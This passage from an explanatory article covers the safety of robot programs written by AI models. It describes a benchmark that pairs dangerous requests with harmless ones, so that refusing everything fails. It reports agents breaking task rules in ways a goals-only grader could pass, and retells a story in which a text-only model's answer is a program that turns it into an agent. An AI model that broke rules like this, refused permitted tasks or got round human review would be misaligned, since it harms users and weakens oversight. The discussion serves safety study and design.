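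Stopping a robot can itself cause harm. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a humanoid robot that freezes mid-step may fall too. An arm that opens its gripper drops whatever it is holding, but one that keeps its gripper closed may keep squeezing somebody's hand. Builders have to define a safe stop in advance for each robot, and sometimes for each phase of a task.

A program that restarts from the top also has to measure the scene again first. Otherwise, it may run as if the gripper were empty when the robot is still holding a knife.

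### Requests that are themselves dangerous

A program can pass all these checks and still do something harmful because a person asked for it. One part of the Embodied First Exam tests whether agents notice such requests. It has 72 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms, some on wheels. The agent has to refuse requests that would cause harm if carried out literally and complete harmless requests of the same kind. The danger may be hidden, or it may appear only after the robot has started. The grader checks what physically happens in the simulation, not what the agent says it will do.

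Pairing dangerous requests with harmless ones matters because an agent that refused everything would pass a test of dangerous requests alone. In the paired test, it would fail every harmless task.

The exam's core set includes the 50 hardest of these tasks. The eight agents failed at least 314 of roughly 430 attempts at them, and even the three strongest agents together passed less than 60% of theirs. In the normal setting, those three reached 60% on only one group of tasks, whose instructions state the safety rules explicitly. The two groups differ in other ways, but the results suggest that agents follow a stated rule more easily than they recognise a danger themselves.

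In many of the failed attempts, the agents handled the objects badly but didn't necessarily cause harm. About a quarter of the failures involved breaking a rule of the task. In some of them, the robot had met all the goals at some point, so a grader that checked only the goals could have passed them.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, was not always the safest. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them passed 13 of the 50 tests that Astra failed, more than in any other part of the exam. Across all tasks in the Standard and Realtime settings, Astra broke rules in 4.4% of its attempts, almost the same rate as the much weaker Qwen3.8 Max (4.5%). Stronger agents get further into a task, which gives them more chances to break rules.

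*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* reports that 13 language models often refused clearly unsafe commands but had trouble anticipating dangers that depended on the situation. In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), nine vision-language models often failed to produce a safe plan even when they recognized the hazard. A builder therefore shouldn't rely on the model that writes the program to also decide whether the task is safe.

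### Returning a plan instead of acting

Some researchers have proposed a more basic safeguard, having AI systems return plans for people to carry out instead of acting themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The tool then explains the action to the user, including its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent executes it.

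Suppose someone asks such a system to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases. A person who sees both plans can reject the first. Karnofsky's everyday example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Eric Drexler, 2019) makes the related argument that even very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a defined task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a text, and another might design a machine part. The development of new AI could also work this way, so people could get the benefits without building a single agent that pursues open-ended goals.

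Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that Google Maps is a misleadingly easy case. Travel time is a simple goal, and a driver can tell whether a route makes sense. A plan to cure a disease could have millions of consequences, more than anyone could read. The system would have to report only some of them, and choosing the right ones requires an accurate model of what people care about. Karnofsky's proposal therefore doesn't avoid the hard problem of giving an AI the right values.

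Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. A system that waits for a person to approve every step is slower and more expensive than one that acts without waiting. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how to use their computing time.

The history of policy programs partly supports this argument. In Merler and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote far better programs when it could experiment in the simulator than when it had to write them in one go. But running a finished program without the model can save time, as it did when robots stacked blocks in *PyRUA-REAL*, so competition doesn't always favour keeping the agent in charge during the run.

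Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) questions whether a system that only returns text is safe. In its story, a user asks a language model how to get a large number of paperclips. The model has no goals and takes no actions, but its answer is a program that repeatedly prompts the same model for the next step and carries out the replies. The user creates an agent by running the program. Veedrac argues that the danger comes from searching for highly effective answers, and that such an answer can be an agent.

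A frozen policy program falls between Karnofsky's two categories. Its aim can't change during a run, and it can't use a method that its code doesn't allow. It may search for a new route, but only among the kinds of movement its author included. In these ways it resembles one of Drexler's bounded services, and reviewers can read and test the whole program before it runs.

A generated program isn't a plan in Karnofsky's sense, because reviewers approve a rule without seeing the actions it will lead to. If the apple program's detector mistakes a red ball for an apple, the robot stops at the ball, and reviewers couldn't have foreseen this from the text they approved. Yudkowsky's objection applies here on a smaller scale, since nobody can check every image the camera might produce. But reviewers can approve limits that hold for all images, such as a maximum speed of 0.1 m/s and a maximum distance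 of 3 m.

A program that calls a language model is harder to review, because it brings the planner back into the run. The core of such a program can be very short:

```
while not finished():
    code = ask_model(goal, newest_image())
    run(code)
```

A reviewer can understand every line of a program and still have almost no idea what the robot will do. The program in Veedrac's story is essentially of this kind. *Code as Policies* did something similar on a smaller scale, since `parse_obj` ran code that the model wrote during the task.

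A program could restrict a model call by asking only whether to go left, go right or stop, and treating any other reply as "stop". The model can still choose badly, but it can't add a fourth action. If each move is at most 10 cm and the loop ends after 30 replies, the robot travels no more than 3 m, whatever the replies are. If the program instead runs any code the model returns, only the robot's controller and the program's isolated environment limit what that code can do.
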